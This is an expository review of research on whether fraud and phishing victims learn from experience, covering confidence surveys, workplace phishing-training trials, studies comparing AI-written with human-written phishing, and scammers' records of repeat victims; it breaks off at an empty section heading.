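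A fraud victim might conclude, "I know that trick now." This is true and useful as long as the trick stays the same. In Fletcher and Pessanha's survey, 38.7% of respondents said that when they or someone they knew avoided a scam, having heard of that particular type had helped most. Another 39.5% credited general knowledge of scammers' methods. But knowing one trick gives no reason to expect that she will do better against a different one, and it could make her more vulnerable if she mistakes it for knowledge of deception in general. She would then resist a patient chatbot that never mentions her bank card less than she would have before the fraud.

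Concluding "I can be fooled" should lower a victim's confidence, while concluding "I know that trick now" should raise it. Surveys of victims' confidence are therefore an indirect way to find out which conclusion is more common.

### Which came first, the confidence or the fraud?

F-Secure (2025), a cybersecurity company, reports that 69% of people believe they can spot a scam and that 43% of those people had fallen victim to one in the past year. The company presents this as a paradox of overconfidence, but the figure means little without the rate among people who doubt their abilities, which could be higher. It is also unclear whether respondents were confident before they were scammed, since some may have become confident because they had just learned from the experience.

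Ueno, Arakawa and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the two in a Japanese survey, *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults*. They compared 56 victims aged 60 or over with 99 people of similar age who had not been defrauded. "Special fraud" is the Japanese police's term for schemes in which criminals impersonate relatives or officials, mostly by telephone. In the most common scheme in this sample, the caller claims that criminals have used the target's account or that a refund is due, then tries to get the target's bank card. Respondents rated statements about themselves from 0 (not applicable) to 3 (applicable). Victims answered twice, once for the time before the fraud and once for the present.

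| Statement | Victims, before the fraud | Victims, after it | Non-victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident of not being scammed | 2.20 | 1.82 | 1.37 |
| Picks up the phone at once | 2.16 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Listens to unknown visitors | 1.43 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Interested in tempting offers | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Looks on the bright side of a suspicious story | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.65 |

Victims rated their confidence before and after the fraud in the same questionnaire, which they completed after the fraud. Their answers suggest that their confidence was high beforehand, then fell but stayed above that of non-victims. They had reported the fraud to the police between September 2018 and August 2019 and filled in the questionnaire in the autumn of 2019, so some were trying to remember how they had felt more than a year earlier. People who have just lost money to a trick may well remember having been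 surer than they were, because they usually tell such stories as "I never thought it would happen to me". Answering for "before" and "after" side by side also encourages people to give different answers. Ueno and colleagues warn readers to interpret the earlier scores with care.

The same problem affects their finding that each extra point of confidence went with about three times the odds of being a victim, because it used the recalled scores. They also cite a police survey on a scheme in which the caller poses as a relative in trouble. Of the victims, 95.2% had thought they would not be victimised, compared with 85.1% of people who escaped an attempt. Since most people in both groups had been confident, confidence was a poor guide to who would be caught.

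The scores for the present don't depend on memory. After the fraud, victims were still more confident than non-victims, by 0.45 points. They also described themselves as less tempted by attractive offers and less inclined to interpret a suspicious story charitably. These answers could come from people who feel warier and safer merely because they think "I know that trick now", or from people whose confidence is justified because they really changed their habits. We can't tell which from the survey, because it didn't test whether victims could recognise a fraud.

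The gap also doesn't show that fraud raised anyone's confidence. If the recalled scores are even roughly right, victims' confidence fell, and the fraud removed a little under half of the original difference between them and non-victims. If the scores are badly wrong, we can't tell whether confidence rose or fell. About 88% of the victims were women, compared with 62% of the non-victims, and the victims had also spent less time in education. Only about a third of the region's older victims from the period took part, and those who felt most ashamed may have stayed away.

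Questioning people before any fraud happens avoids relying on their memory afterwards. *The causes and consequences of financial fraud among older Americans* (Gamble, Boyle and colleagues, 2014) used yearly interviews with older people in the Chicago area who had no dementia diagnosis at the time. The participants answered nine questions about finance, such as what mutual funds hold, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 3. Gamble and colleagues defined overconfidence as the sum of the ratings for wrong answers. A person who got three questions wrong would score 9 if they felt extremely confident each time, and 0 if they admitted to guessing.

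Of 787 participants, 93 reported in at least one interview that they had been victims of financial fraud in the past year. Their average overconfidence was 4.89, compared with 4.08 for the others. An increase of one standard deviation in overconfidence was associated with 26% higher odds of fraud, a modest effect. Neither total confidence nor financial knowledge reliably predicted fraud, but being confident while wrong did. This fits the idea that people who think "I know that trick now" are at risk when their confidence exceeds their knowledge.

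Even here the order of events is only partly clear. Gamble and colleagues measured overconfidence at the first interview, when 31 of the 93 victims already reported having been defrauded, so for a third of the victims the measurement came after the fraud it was meant to predict. The questions were also about finance, and someone who is wrong about bond prices can still judge strangers well.

Gamble and colleagues then measured how people's appetite for risk, but not their confidence, changed after fraud. They asked whether people would accept an imaginary gamble with an even chance of doubling their yearly income or losing 10% of it. The share who would accept rose from 12% to 29% among the 59 victims they could follow from before the fraud to after it, and stayed at 20% among 536 non-victims. When the researchers matched each victim with a non-victim of similar age and overconfidence, the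 change among victims was 22 percentage points higher than among non-victims.

They explain this with earlier research in which people who had lost money took more risks in the hope of breaking even. This explanation doesn't require either conclusion about tricks. A victim may know that they can be fooled and still find a risky offer more attractive because they need the money back. But the increase amounts to about ten people, and victims started well below non-victims, so part of it may be chance variation evening out. Victims also became no keener on a gamble that could cost them 20% of their income. The 10% gamble is very favourable on average, so accepting it is not a sign of poor judgement.

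These studies give some support to the view that misplaced confidence makes people more likely to be defrauded, but very little to the view that being defrauded causes misplaced confidence. The Japanese victims' own accounts suggest that their confidence fell after the fraud. The pessimistic expectation may still hold in a weaker form, in which confident people remain more confident than others even after being defrauded.

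### Confidence after a lesson

Researchers know more about how lessons affect confidence, because they can assign lessons at random and ask people about their confidence before and after. A fall in confidence isn't always desirable, because people who feel helpless may not bother to protect themselves. Fletcher and Pessanha recommend pairing any message about personal risk with practical ways to avoid that risk.

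In *When awareness is not enough*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 765 university students in China. They measured students' awareness of the threat from online scams, their self-efficacy (confidence in their ability to identify, check and deal with scams) and their preventive behaviour, such as keeping personal information private. In a statistical model that also included general susceptibility to fraud, self-efficacy was more strongly linked to preventive behaviour (a standardised coefficient of 0.353) than awareness was (0.149). Awareness did not reliably predict self-efficacy.

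The answers were all self-reports from a single questionnaire, which weakens them as evidence in favour of confidence, because students who think of themselves as careful will probably claim both the ability and the habits. Chen and colleagues also sorted the students into three groups by traits that make people susceptible, such as making hasty decisions and knowing little about fraud. The least susceptible group was the most confident in its ability to cope, at 4.32 on a five-point scale. But the most susceptible group was more confident than the moderately susceptible group (3.93 against 3.64), even though its members knew less about fraud and were more willing to take financial risks. The survey did not record whether anyone had lost money to a scam, so it can't show whether the students' confidence was justified.

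In *Spot the Scam*, Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026) asked 106 younger and 108 older American adults to judge 24 emails, half of them scams, and to rate their confidence in each judgment from 0 to 10. One group then read a list of warning signs, including a wrong sender address, misspellings and urgency. A second group read the list, typed out the signs and had to click on them in three sample scams. A control group learned no signs. Everyone then judged 24 new emails.

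| Group | Scams judged correctly | Legitimate emails judged correctly | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 70% → 67% | 65% → 63% | 7.09 → 7.08 |
| Reading only | 74% → 80% | 60% → 54% | 6.81 → 7.30 |
| Interactive lesson | 70% → 81% | 59% → 46% | 7.25 → 7.68 |

No group got better at telling scams from legitimate emails, as measured by d′. Both lessons made people readier to call an email a scam, and after the interactive lesson they misjudged more than half of the legitimate emails. Confidence rose by almost half a point in both trained groups and stayed flat in the control group. Alberts and colleagues assigned the lessons at random, so their experiment gives much better evidence than the surveys do that exposure to deception can cause unearned confidence. But this exposure came from a lesson, and experiencing a real fraud may have a different effect.

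The link between confidence and accuracy also changed. Before the lessons, people tended to be more accurate when they felt surer, for both scams and legitimate emails. After the interactive lesson, this was still true for scams, but for legitimate emails, the surer people felt, the more likely they were to be wrong. This is probably because they had learned the signs of a scam and felt sure whenever they saw one, even though legitimate emails also contain some of those signs, such as links and deadlines.

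Alberts and colleagues suggest that reading the list may have given some participants false confidence. They also suggest that people may have felt safer because they noticed they had become more cautious. They consider the extra caution useful, but it applies only to emails that contain the signs on the list. A scam written with a language model may have few of those signs, which raises the risk of negative transfer, and the confidence people gained from the lesson could increase that risk further.

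People learned from the lesson what to look for, but they were never shown which of their own first 24 judgments had been wrong. That step made the training effective in Sagarin and colleagues' third study. Adding it here would be easy, and would test whether proof of their own mistakes can keep people's confidence from rising faster than their skill.

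## Practice phishing emails at work

Phishing means sending messages under a false identity to get people to click a harmful link, open an infected file or hand over a password. Many employers already run embedded phishing training, often several times a year. They send staff a harmless imitation of a phishing email, and anyone who falls for it immediately sees a page that reveals the trick and offers a lesson. The idea is that people learn best right after a mistake.

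Researchers can't defraud people at random, but sending practice phishing emails comes fairly close. The emails reach employees during a normal working day, and software records what they do, so the results don't depend on employees remembering how careful they were. The main difference from real fraud is that the employee loses no money and later learns that the IT department sent the email.

### Eight months in a hospital system

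In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. Each employee received one practice phishing email a month for eight months of 2023, from a set of ten. The hospital had randomly divided its staff into five groups of about 3,950. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. People in the other four groups who clicked got a lesson, either a page to read or an interactive exercise, with either general advice or advice about the email they had just clicked on.

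Across all the emails, the click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the control group. In a statistical model that adjusted for the choice of email and people's earlier clicks, training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%. This effect is unlikely to be chance, but the lure (the story an email uses as bait) affected clicking far more. Average click rates ranged from 1.8% for an Outlook password reset to 30.8% for a change in vacation policy. The table shows six of the ten lures.

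| Subject of the email | Control group | Range across the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.62% | 1.52–2.41% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.44% | 0.97–1.27% |
| Building evacuation | 11.67% | 8.25–9.32% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.39% | 16.37–20.07% |
| Dress code | 29.96% | 26.88–27.41% |
| Vacation policy | 31.02% | 29.85–31.99% |

Trained staff did much better on the email about a login problem but not on the one about a password reset, although the two stories are nearly the same. Training made almost no difference on the most tempting email.

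The 1.7 points are the programme's effect across the whole workforce. The effect on people who saw a lesson was probably larger, because only people who clicked got one, and fewer than one in ten clicked in the first month. By the eighth month, 56% of staff had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails.

More than half of visits to the lessons lasted under ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of the lessons. Those who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on later practice phishing emails than trained colleagues who hadn't. People who completed reading lessons had no such advantage, and each additional one they completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking.

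These comparisons are weaker than the main one because people chose whether to finish the lessons, and careful people may be both more likely to finish and less likely to click. Ho and colleagues reasonably argue that, if so, those who finished the reading lessons should have done better too. But the interactive lessons took more effort and fewer people finished them, so those who did may have been the most careful employees. Employees also had to click on several emails before they could complete several lessons.

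The hospital's annual security course, which employees had to take whether or not they had failed a phishing test, did no better. Ho and colleagues found no reliable link between how recently people had taken it and how often they clicked on practice phishing emails.

### A company where trained staff did worse

Training had done worse in an earlier trial. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes how 14,733 employees of a large company each received eight fake emails over 15 months. The researchers counted clicks and "dangerous actions", such as entering a password on the fake site. Only a random half of the employees saw a training page after a dangerous action.

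The half with training took 2,730 dangerous actions, 27% more than the 2,155 in the half without. They also clicked more often (3,593 times against 3,087). As a share of emails sent, dangerous actions came to about 4.6% with training and 3.7% without. The harm was therefore about one percentage point, which is small, like the benefit in San Diego.

The researchers suggest that the training page gave people a false sense of security. They base this on a questionnaire completed by 151 of the 1,000 employees they sent it to. Among those who remembered the page, 43% agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Unlike the illusion of invulnerability, this is confidence in the employer's defences rather than in one's own judgment. But the answers were anonymous, so nobody can tell whether the people who felt safe were the ones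 who fell for the next email. Feeling protected is also partly reasonable at a company that filters its email.

The same research group studied this further in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024). They interviewed 25 employees, 20 of whom had fallen for at least two of three test emails. Some thought the training page was a security feature that had just stopped a real attack. One was confident that every phishing email they had received at work was a test, and had failed two of those tests. So some employees do feel falsely secure, but interviews with 25 volunteers can't show how common this is or whether it makes people click on more phishing emails.

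### The lesson or the reminder

The interviews came at the end of an experiment in which Lain and colleagues sent three fake emails to 4,554 employees within six weeks. This time, training helped a little. Among control employees who fell for at least one email, 7.9% fell for all three, compared with 0.7% of those who got the usual training page. Those percentages represent only ten people and one person, respectively. The shares who fell for exactly two emails were similar, as were the two groups' clicks.

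Employees in another group who made a mistake got an email the next morning instead of a lesson, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. Only 1.5% of those who had fallen for one email fell for all three, and they clicked on fewer emails than people who got the training page. Lain and colleagues conclude that training works by reminding people that phishing exists, and that the content of the lesson adds little. But their warning email also threatened a consequence and went to the employee's manager, and no group in the experiment got a reminder alone.

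The interviews make their conclusion more plausible. Almost nobody had read the training page, and the few who had read it said they already knew the rules. One employee who had clicked on all three emails explained, "ah, mail? Ah, link? That's just my way of working". Chun and colleagues also found a gap between knowing a tactic and resisting it, but the problem here was inattention. These employees hadn't stopped to ask whether the email was genuine.

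If training mainly keeps people alert, its effect should depend on how recently they had a reminder. Practice emails came at least two weeks apart in the six-week experiment, about once a month in San Diego, and about every two months on average in the 15-month trial. The results get worse in the same order, from a modest benefit to a very small one to apparent harm. Lain and colleagues suggest spacing as a reason for the conflicting results. However, three studies in different workplaces are weak evidence, and fading alertness can only explain why a benefit disappears. For trained staff to do worse than untrained staff, the training must also do some harm that outlasts the alertness, perhaps by giving them a false sense of security.

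### What one mistake does to the next decision

In the randomised trials, people in every group fell for the emails and the groups differed only in what happened afterwards, so the trials can't show whether falling for one email makes a person better or worse at handling the next. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied this question using the records of 19,341 university employees, who each received up to 17 fake emails between 2016 and 2020 and saw a lesson if they clicked.

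Of the people who clicked on one email, 20.0% also clicked on the next, compared with 9.3% of those who hadn't clicked. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people, such as how busy they are or how well they know computers. After adjusting for such differences, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. It also raised the chance of reporting the next email by 0.8 points.

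These estimates depend heavily on the statistical model. One simpler method gave the opposite result, a fall of almost nine points. The researchers reject that result as a known distortion that occurs when records cover only a few emails per person. The adjustment can't account for every difference between people, so the true effect could be close to zero. Still, these records give no good reason to think that a harmless mistake makes people more careful.

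Hydari and colleagues found that people who had clicked on one phishing email were more likely to click on another, especially if it used the same tricks. They recorded whether each email relied on authority, urgency, money, curiosity or knowledge of the workplace. An earlier click was associated with a 4.1 percentage point higher chance of another when the next email shared none of these features with the last one, and an 11.1 percentage point higher chance when it shared all of them. The first click may not have caused the second, however. Someone who always hurries to answer urgent messages will click on two urgent emails in a row whether or not the first one taught them anything.

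People who spent at least 20 seconds on the lesson page were also slightly more likely to click again than those who left within ten seconds. Hydari and colleagues suspect that a friendly page with no consequences teaches people that clicking is safe. Repeat clicking almost disappeared after pages that both explained how the email had played on feelings or mental shortcuts and told people how to report the next one. Similarly, in the experiment by Sagarin and colleagues, showing people that they were vulnerable themselves worked best. But the page designs were not randomly assigned, and the pages about feelings and shortcuts followed only emails that appealed to curiosity. People who clicked on those emails were less likely to repeat their mistake anyway.

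### Why other studies found larger benefits

Much of the earlier research is more favourable to training, according to a review by Ho and colleagues. In laboratory studies, volunteers who fell for a fake email and then got a lesson became better at spotting phishing, and they remembered the lesson for at least several days. Employees at some workplaces also clicked less often as training went on. In the largest of the favourable workplace studies, Siadati and colleagues analysed eight months of results from 26 different lures at a company with 19,000 employees, and concluded that training helped people recognise persuasive emails.

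The setting explains part of the difference. In one laboratory study, participants spent 15 minutes on the training, while most hospital employees closed the training page within seconds. Volunteers in a phishing experiment also expect to judge emails, whereas employees are trying to get through their inbox. The laboratory studies show that people can learn from these lessons if they study them, but few employees do so at work.

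A test given soon after training will also overstate the training's lasting benefit. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which people scored higher on security tests right after a course but had lost the gain four or five months later, and one in which the gain was gone within a month.

Changing the lure between tests can make training look more or less effective than it is. Several workplace studies that reported falling click rates had no untrained group for comparison. If a company sends the vacation email in January and the password email in June, clicks will fall steeply even if nobody has learned anything. Siadati and colleagues tried to correct statistically for differences between lures, but they did not randomly assign employees to groups, so their result is weaker evidence than the hospital trial's.

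The most trustworthy estimate is that practice emails help a little when they are sent often, but may have no effect or backfire when they aren't. Even a small benefit can matter, because in a workforce of 20,000, a gap of 1.7 percentage points means 340 fewer clicks on an email that reaches everyone. But if 10% would have clicked without training, more than 1,600 people would still click, and one click may be enough for an attacker.

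The click counts also come only from fake emails, so part of any drop in clicks may just be people opening fewer links overall, including links their managers need them to open.

### When AI writes the email

In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), a study of 112 people, phishing emails written by the language model GPT-4 were much less effective than emails that people had designed around psychological principles. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found no difference between AI and human experts at spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to the individual recipient. Ordinary scam emails got only 12% of recipients to click. The study split its 101 participants among four kinds of email, about 25 for each, so a few clicks could have changed the ranking. The same figures appeared in *Evaluating Large Language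 Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), so they describe models that are now at least two years old.

A much larger experiment gave a different ranking. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested 7,741 employees of a German university with personalised and generic emails, some written by AI and some by people.

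| Study | Type of email | Clicked, AI-written | Clicked, human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | Generic | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Personalised | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Personalised | 10.0% | 24.2% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic | 3.7% | 4.1% |

Only 99 people in the German experiment received personalised emails written by humans, but the lead these emails had over AI-written ones is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. For generic emails, whether a human or AI wrote them made no real difference. AI does change the price of personalising, which Czybik and colleagues put at about three cents an email.

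Czybik and colleagues report that personalising AI emails almost tripled the click rate compared with generic ones. That overstates the effect, because personalised emails went only to people with information about themselves online, who were also more likely than others to click on generic emails. When the researchers sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen members of this group, about 6% clicked. The click rate for personalised emails was about 1.7 times that.

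All the participants received a briefing with training material a week before the emails began. They had already had security training, according to *AI Goes Phishing*, a statement by BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind the study. About one in ten still clicked on a personalised AI email. The study had no untrained group, so we can't tell how many more people would have clicked without the training and warning.

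The university had also run two exercises with fake password emails in 2024, in which 5.3% and 7.0% of recipients clicked. In the new experiment, 4.1% clicked on a similar human-written email. Czybik and colleagues think staff may have become better at recognising this familiar type, though they also mention holidays and inactive accounts as possible reasons. To protect privacy, they analysed clicks only in aggregate, so they can't show whether people who had clicked in 2024 did better or worse against AI. The other comparisons don't appear to report results by previous training or clicking either.

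In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people with moderate knowledge of phishing found personalised AI emails less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry collection. They only rated the emails and didn't have to act on them. The result also can't show whether people who knew less about phishing would have been even more trusting.

In the hospital trial, training lowered click rates by 1.7 percentage points on average, while the choice of lure changed them by 29, and training didn't help with the most convincing lure. If AI lets criminals tailor emails to each person's job as well as the vacation email suited hospital staff, lessons about the signs of phishing will probably help even less than they do now. But if Lain and colleagues are right that the benefit comes from being reminded, it may survive, because people can stop to check an unexpected request even when the email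 has no spelling mistakes.

Some checks don't depend on alertness. In the 15-month trial, employees who saw a warning above the fake emails took about a third as many dangerous actions as those who saw none. But the company put these warnings only on its test emails, so some people may have learned that a warning meant a test. Ho and colleagues recommend password managers, which fill in a password only on the site it belongs to. A password manager leaves the password box empty on a fake site, however well AI has written the email that led there.

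## Repeat victims in the records of mail scammers

An employee who falls for a practice phishing email loses nothing, so they may learn little from it. A real loss might teach more. The largest source of evidence on what people do after a real loss is the careful records that mail scammers kept of everyone who paid them.

The US Postal Inspection Service seized the customer databases of four mail-fraud operations that ran at various times between 1999 and 2018. DeLiema, Langton and colleagues (2024), in *Fraud victimization across the lifespan*, merged these databases into a single history of 1.33 million Americans who had sent money. Two operations sent letters from supposed psychics who offered to reveal the future for a small fee. The other two told people they had won a lottery or sweepstake and had to pay to collect the prize.

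Fraud surveys depend on victims remembering and admitting what happened. The scammers' records avoid both problems, but they were messy, with misspelled names and several versions of the same address. *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention* (Langton, Preble and colleagues, 2023), the project's final report, describes how the researchers trained software to recognise entries that belonged to the same person. Checking samples by hand showed that about 0.4% of the resulting identities mixed up different people and that the software had missed at least 2.9% of the true matches. The records therefore slightly understate how often people paid again.

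### From one payment to 562

The final report counts 1.38 million victims, slightly more than the later article does. They made 11.9 million payments, and about 62% of the victims paid more than once.

| Number of payments | Share of victims | Share of the scammers' revenue | Average total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 3% | $22 |
| 2 to 20 | 53% | 35% | about $160 |
| More than 20 | 9% | 62% | $1,771 |

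Even the 38% may include people who fell for other frauds, since the records cover only four operations. People who stopped paying hadn't necessarily learned anything either, because some will have died, moved or dropped off the mailing list.

Individual payments stayed small. In the sweepstakes scams, the average was $24 for the first payment and $25 for payments after the twentieth. In the psychic scams, the average rose from $20 for the first payment to $32 for the second and changed little after that. But payments became more frequent, with the average gap falling from 201 days between the first and second payments to 20 days between payments after the twentieth.

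The later averages leave out nearly everyone who pays slowly, because someone who pays every 201 days needs 11 years to reach a twenty-first payment. The shrinking gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people's resistance wore down with every payment. Langton and colleagues also suggest that the pace may partly reflect how often the scammers wrote.

In *Older Victims of Mass Marketing Scams*, DeLiema and Langton (2021) looked at the 10,000 most frequent payers in an earlier version of the data. Each had paid between 82 and 562 times. They were 78 years old on average and had lost about $4,700 each.

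Someone who pays 562 times has not learned to stop, but they may never have found out that they were being deceived. A $24 fee that brings no prize looks much like a losing lottery ticket. Langton and colleagues interviewed three former victims of mail scams and two adult children of victims. One victim did not know that the letters were fraudulent until the Postal Inspection Service contacted them. Another had suspected it but enjoyed daydreaming about the winnings too much to stop. A victim also said that they would have stopped sooner if they had known that the chance of a prize was zero rather than just small.

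Five interviews can't show how common any of this is, but they fit the earlier point that fraud victims often don't get the refutation that inoculation provides.

### Age and the next payment

To find out whether older victims were more likely to pay again, the researchers used a survival model, which estimates how the risk of an event changes over time. The simplest survival models follow each person until one event, such as death, but a victim can pay a scammer many times. In *Aging and Mass Marketing Fraud* (2024), a conference summary of the analysis, DeLiema, Langton and colleagues report using the Prentice-Williams-Peterson version, which is designed for repeated events.

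This version groups people by how many times they have already paid. A 75-year-old who has paid four times is compared only with other people who have paid four times, and the model estimates the risk of a fifth payment among those who haven't yet made one. People who never paid again still count for as long as the records cover them. In simplified form:

risk of the next payment at time t = h<sub>k</sub>(t) × r

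Here h<sub>k</sub>(t) is the underlying risk for people with k earlier payments, and r is the ratio for their age group. Victims in their fifties are the reference group, with a ratio of 1. The ratio was 1.09 for victims in their seventies and eighties and 0.76 for those aged 18 to 29. If 10% of victims in their fifties would pay again within a given period, just under 11% of comparable victims in their seventies would.

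The difference is modest, but older people bore much more of the total harm. In the psychic scams, where the scammers recorded victims' ages, people in their eighties accounted for 15% of victims but 27% of payments. The gap in the model is smaller because it compares people who have already paid the same number of times, which removes the effect of frequent payers tending to be older. Older victims did not pay again any sooner than those in their fifties, so the difference may lie more in whether people paid again than in how quickly.

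Older people may also have received more letters. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers’ Own Records* (2025), the databases include payments but not the letters people ignored. A man who answered three letters out of three looks the same in these records as a man who answered three out of 300, although the second resisted almost every attempt.

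Everyone in the data paid at least once, which is the most important limit on what the data can show about learning. To find out whether a first fraud raises or lowers later risk, researchers would need to compare these people with similar people who had never been defrauded, and the databases contain none. The survival model doesn't solve this problem, because it allows the underlying risk to differ after one payment and after five but can't explain the difference.

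### Were repeat victims different from the start?

One explanation for repeat victimization is that some people were easier to defraud all along. They may like gambling, trust strangers or have trouble judging an offer, and whatever led them to pay the first time leads them to pay again. Criminologists call this risk heterogeneity. Under this explanation, the first fraud shows that a person was already at risk but doesn't change that risk.

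DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Do older adults' "routine activities" increase fraud risk?*, looked for such differences in a survey of 905 known victims, whose average age was 75. Postal inspectors had intercepted payments sent from their addresses to scammers. Of the respondents, 49% said they had lost money to a prize or grant fraud in the past year, and 12% to someone posing as a romantic partner, friend or relative.

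Respondents who were lonely, liked financial risk or played the lottery reported more kinds of fraud. So did those who would struggle to find $2,000 in an emergency, and those who tended to open all their mail, answer unknown callers and stay on the line with telemarketers. Living alone, seeing friends and family often, and asking trusted people for financial advice made no measurable difference.

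*The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* (2024), a fuller analysis by DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, counted the separate incidents reported by the 823 respondents aged 60 or over. Each one-point increase on a three-point loneliness scale was associated with 46% more incidents. People who had bought both scratch cards and other lottery tickets in the past month reported 50% more incidents than people who had bought neither.

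Loneliness may be less important than these figures suggest, because they are self-reported. *Self-Reported Fraud Versus Observed Victimization Incidents* (2024) also counted payments recorded by postal inspectors. People who played the lottery or liked financial risk had more incidents on both measures, but lonely people had more only on the self-reported measure. Lonely people may be more likely to recognise or admit fraud, or may fall for kinds of fraud that don't arrive by mail.

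More than a third of the older respondents reported no fraud in the past year, although inspectors had intercepted a payment from their address. Some were probably right, since the payment could have been made more than a year earlier or by someone else in the household. Others may have forgotten, felt ashamed or still believed the offer was real.

The link with lottery play fits the idea of a lasting taste for long shots, which probably predated the first scam letter. But the survey measured everything after the fraud and had no comparison group of non-victims. Even if such differences between people last, their behaviour can change. In a randomised trial by Langton and colleagues, a series of mailed warnings lowered the share of past victims who paid again within four months from 28.6% to 23.5%.

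### Could the first fraud have made them more vulnerable?

The first fraud may also do harm that makes the next one more likely. A victim in debt needs a prize more, and one who has hidden the loss from their family has nobody to ask about the next letter. Others may keep paying, hoping to get their money back. Criminologists call this state dependence, because the risk depends on what has already happened to the person.

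Financial trouble and loneliness fit both this explanation and the previous one. Respondents who couldn't easily find $2,000 reported 30% more incidents, but poverty may have drawn them to the offers or resulted from them. Langton and colleagues found that long-term repeat victims lacked companionship more often than new victims, and say the isolation could be either a cause or a result of the fraud.

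Debt seems unlikely to be the main reason people paid a second time. People who paid once lost $22 on average, which is unlikely to ruin a household or lead anyone to take desperate risks. Debt is a more plausible reason for people who paid dozens of times, especially since many of the surveyed victims had low incomes. It may also matter much more after investment or romance fraud, where victims can lose their savings. Gamble and colleagues found that some fraud victims became more willing to accept a gamble, which would fit this explanation, but the finding rested on very few people.

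Snyder and Golladay, in *It Happened Again*, compared single and repeat victims of financial fraud in a national survey and found some support for state dependence and less for risk heterogeneity. This is a useful counterweight to the survey of mail-fraud victims. But researchers can only rule out lasting differences that a survey measures. If it doesn't measure a taste for long shots, for example, the effect of that taste can look like an effect of the first fraud.

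### Lists of people who pay

A third explanation is that answering one scam letter brings more of them, which gives victims more chances to make a mistake even if they themselves haven't changed. Someone who answers has shown that their address is correct, that they open their mail and that they will send money. Langton and colleagues describe how scammers put such people on "suckers lists", which they trade, rent and sell to each other.

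Most of the people Langton and colleagues interviewed said they or their parent had received three to five scam letters a day. Those who stopped answering said they soon got fewer letters. One recalled that a scammer gave up after one or two letters went unanswered.

Retargeting can hide a large improvement in a victim's judgment. Suppose a woman receives ten scam letters in a year and sends money in reply to one. Scammers add her name to a list, and the next year she receives 100. If she has become five times as careful, she will reply to only one letter in fifty, but the scammers' records will show two payments, twice as many as the year before.

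In a recovery scam, a criminal poses as a lawyer, an investigator or a government official and offers to get a past victim's lost money back for a fee. The victim may have fully understood the first fraud, and the offer makes sense only to someone who knows they were cheated. A lesson about fake prizes is little help here, because the criminal agrees that the prize was fake, but a habit of checking with the real agency would still help.

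The next fraud can also differ entirely from the last. In *Why Scammers Target Victims of Previous Fraud for Their Next Score*, the American bank Synovus mentions a Philadelphia man who lost a total of $1 million to a customer-service scam and then a romance scam.

None of these studies measured how many extra approaches a victim receives, so they can't show how much of the repeat victimization comes from lists. Lists may also make the past less useful as a guide to future risk from AI, because a criminal who writes messages with AI can buy the same names. Past victims would then face more AI-written attempts than other people, even if they were better at resisting each one.

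### How people can learn and still do worse

Lasting differences between people can hide learning even if everyone receives the same number of letters. In an invented population of 1,000 people, 100 face a 50% risk of being defrauded each year and the other 900 face a 5% risk. In the first year, fraudsters defraud 50 of the high-risk people and 45 of the low-risk people. All 95 victims learn from the experience, which cuts each one's risk by a fifth. Nobody else's risk changes.

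| In the second year | High-risk people | Low-risk people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past victims | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Their risk | 40% | 4% | 22.9% |
| Number defrauded again | 20 | 1.8 | 21.8 |
| People not defrauded in the first year | 50 | 855 | 905 |
| Their risk | 50% | 5% | 7.5% |
| Number defrauded | 25 | 42.75 | 67.75 |

About 23% of past victims are defrauded in the second year, compared with 7.5% of the others, even though being defrauded lowered every victim's risk. The rate is higher among past victims because more than half of them are high-risk people, compared with about one in eighteen of the others. Someone who saw only the two rates might wrongly conclude that fraud triples a person's risk.

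Without any learning, 28.7% of past victims would have been defrauded again, so what victims learned did prevent some frauds. But it would have had to cut each victim's risk by about 74% for past victims to be defrauded no more often than everyone else, and few lessons are that effective.

Suppose a second fraud cuts a victim's risk by another fifth, to 32% for high-risk people and 3.2% for low-risk people. Of the roughly 22 people defrauded in both years, 20 are high-risk, so about 30% of the 22 will be defrauded in the third year. That is up from 23% after the first fraud, even though each fraud made the victims more careful.

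Real victims show a similar rise. Among households that received no warnings in the trial by Langton and colleagues, 9% of those known to have paid once before paid again within four months, compared with 29% of more recent repeat victims and 32% of households that also appeared in the seized records. Sorting of this kind could explain the whole pattern, as could damage from earlier frauds or receiving more scam letters.

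The second-year figures in the example are just as ambiguous. They would look almost the same if everyone had started with a risk of 7.5% and being defrauded had tripled it. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to compare people who had the same risk before the first fraud. In the example, high-risk victims have a 40% risk in the second year and high-risk people who escaped fraud in the first year have a 50% risk, but in reality nobody knows who belongs in which group. Together, the characteristics that DeLiema, Gao and colleagues measured in older victims explained only 23% of the variation in how much fraud they reported.

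### Past responders and a new offer

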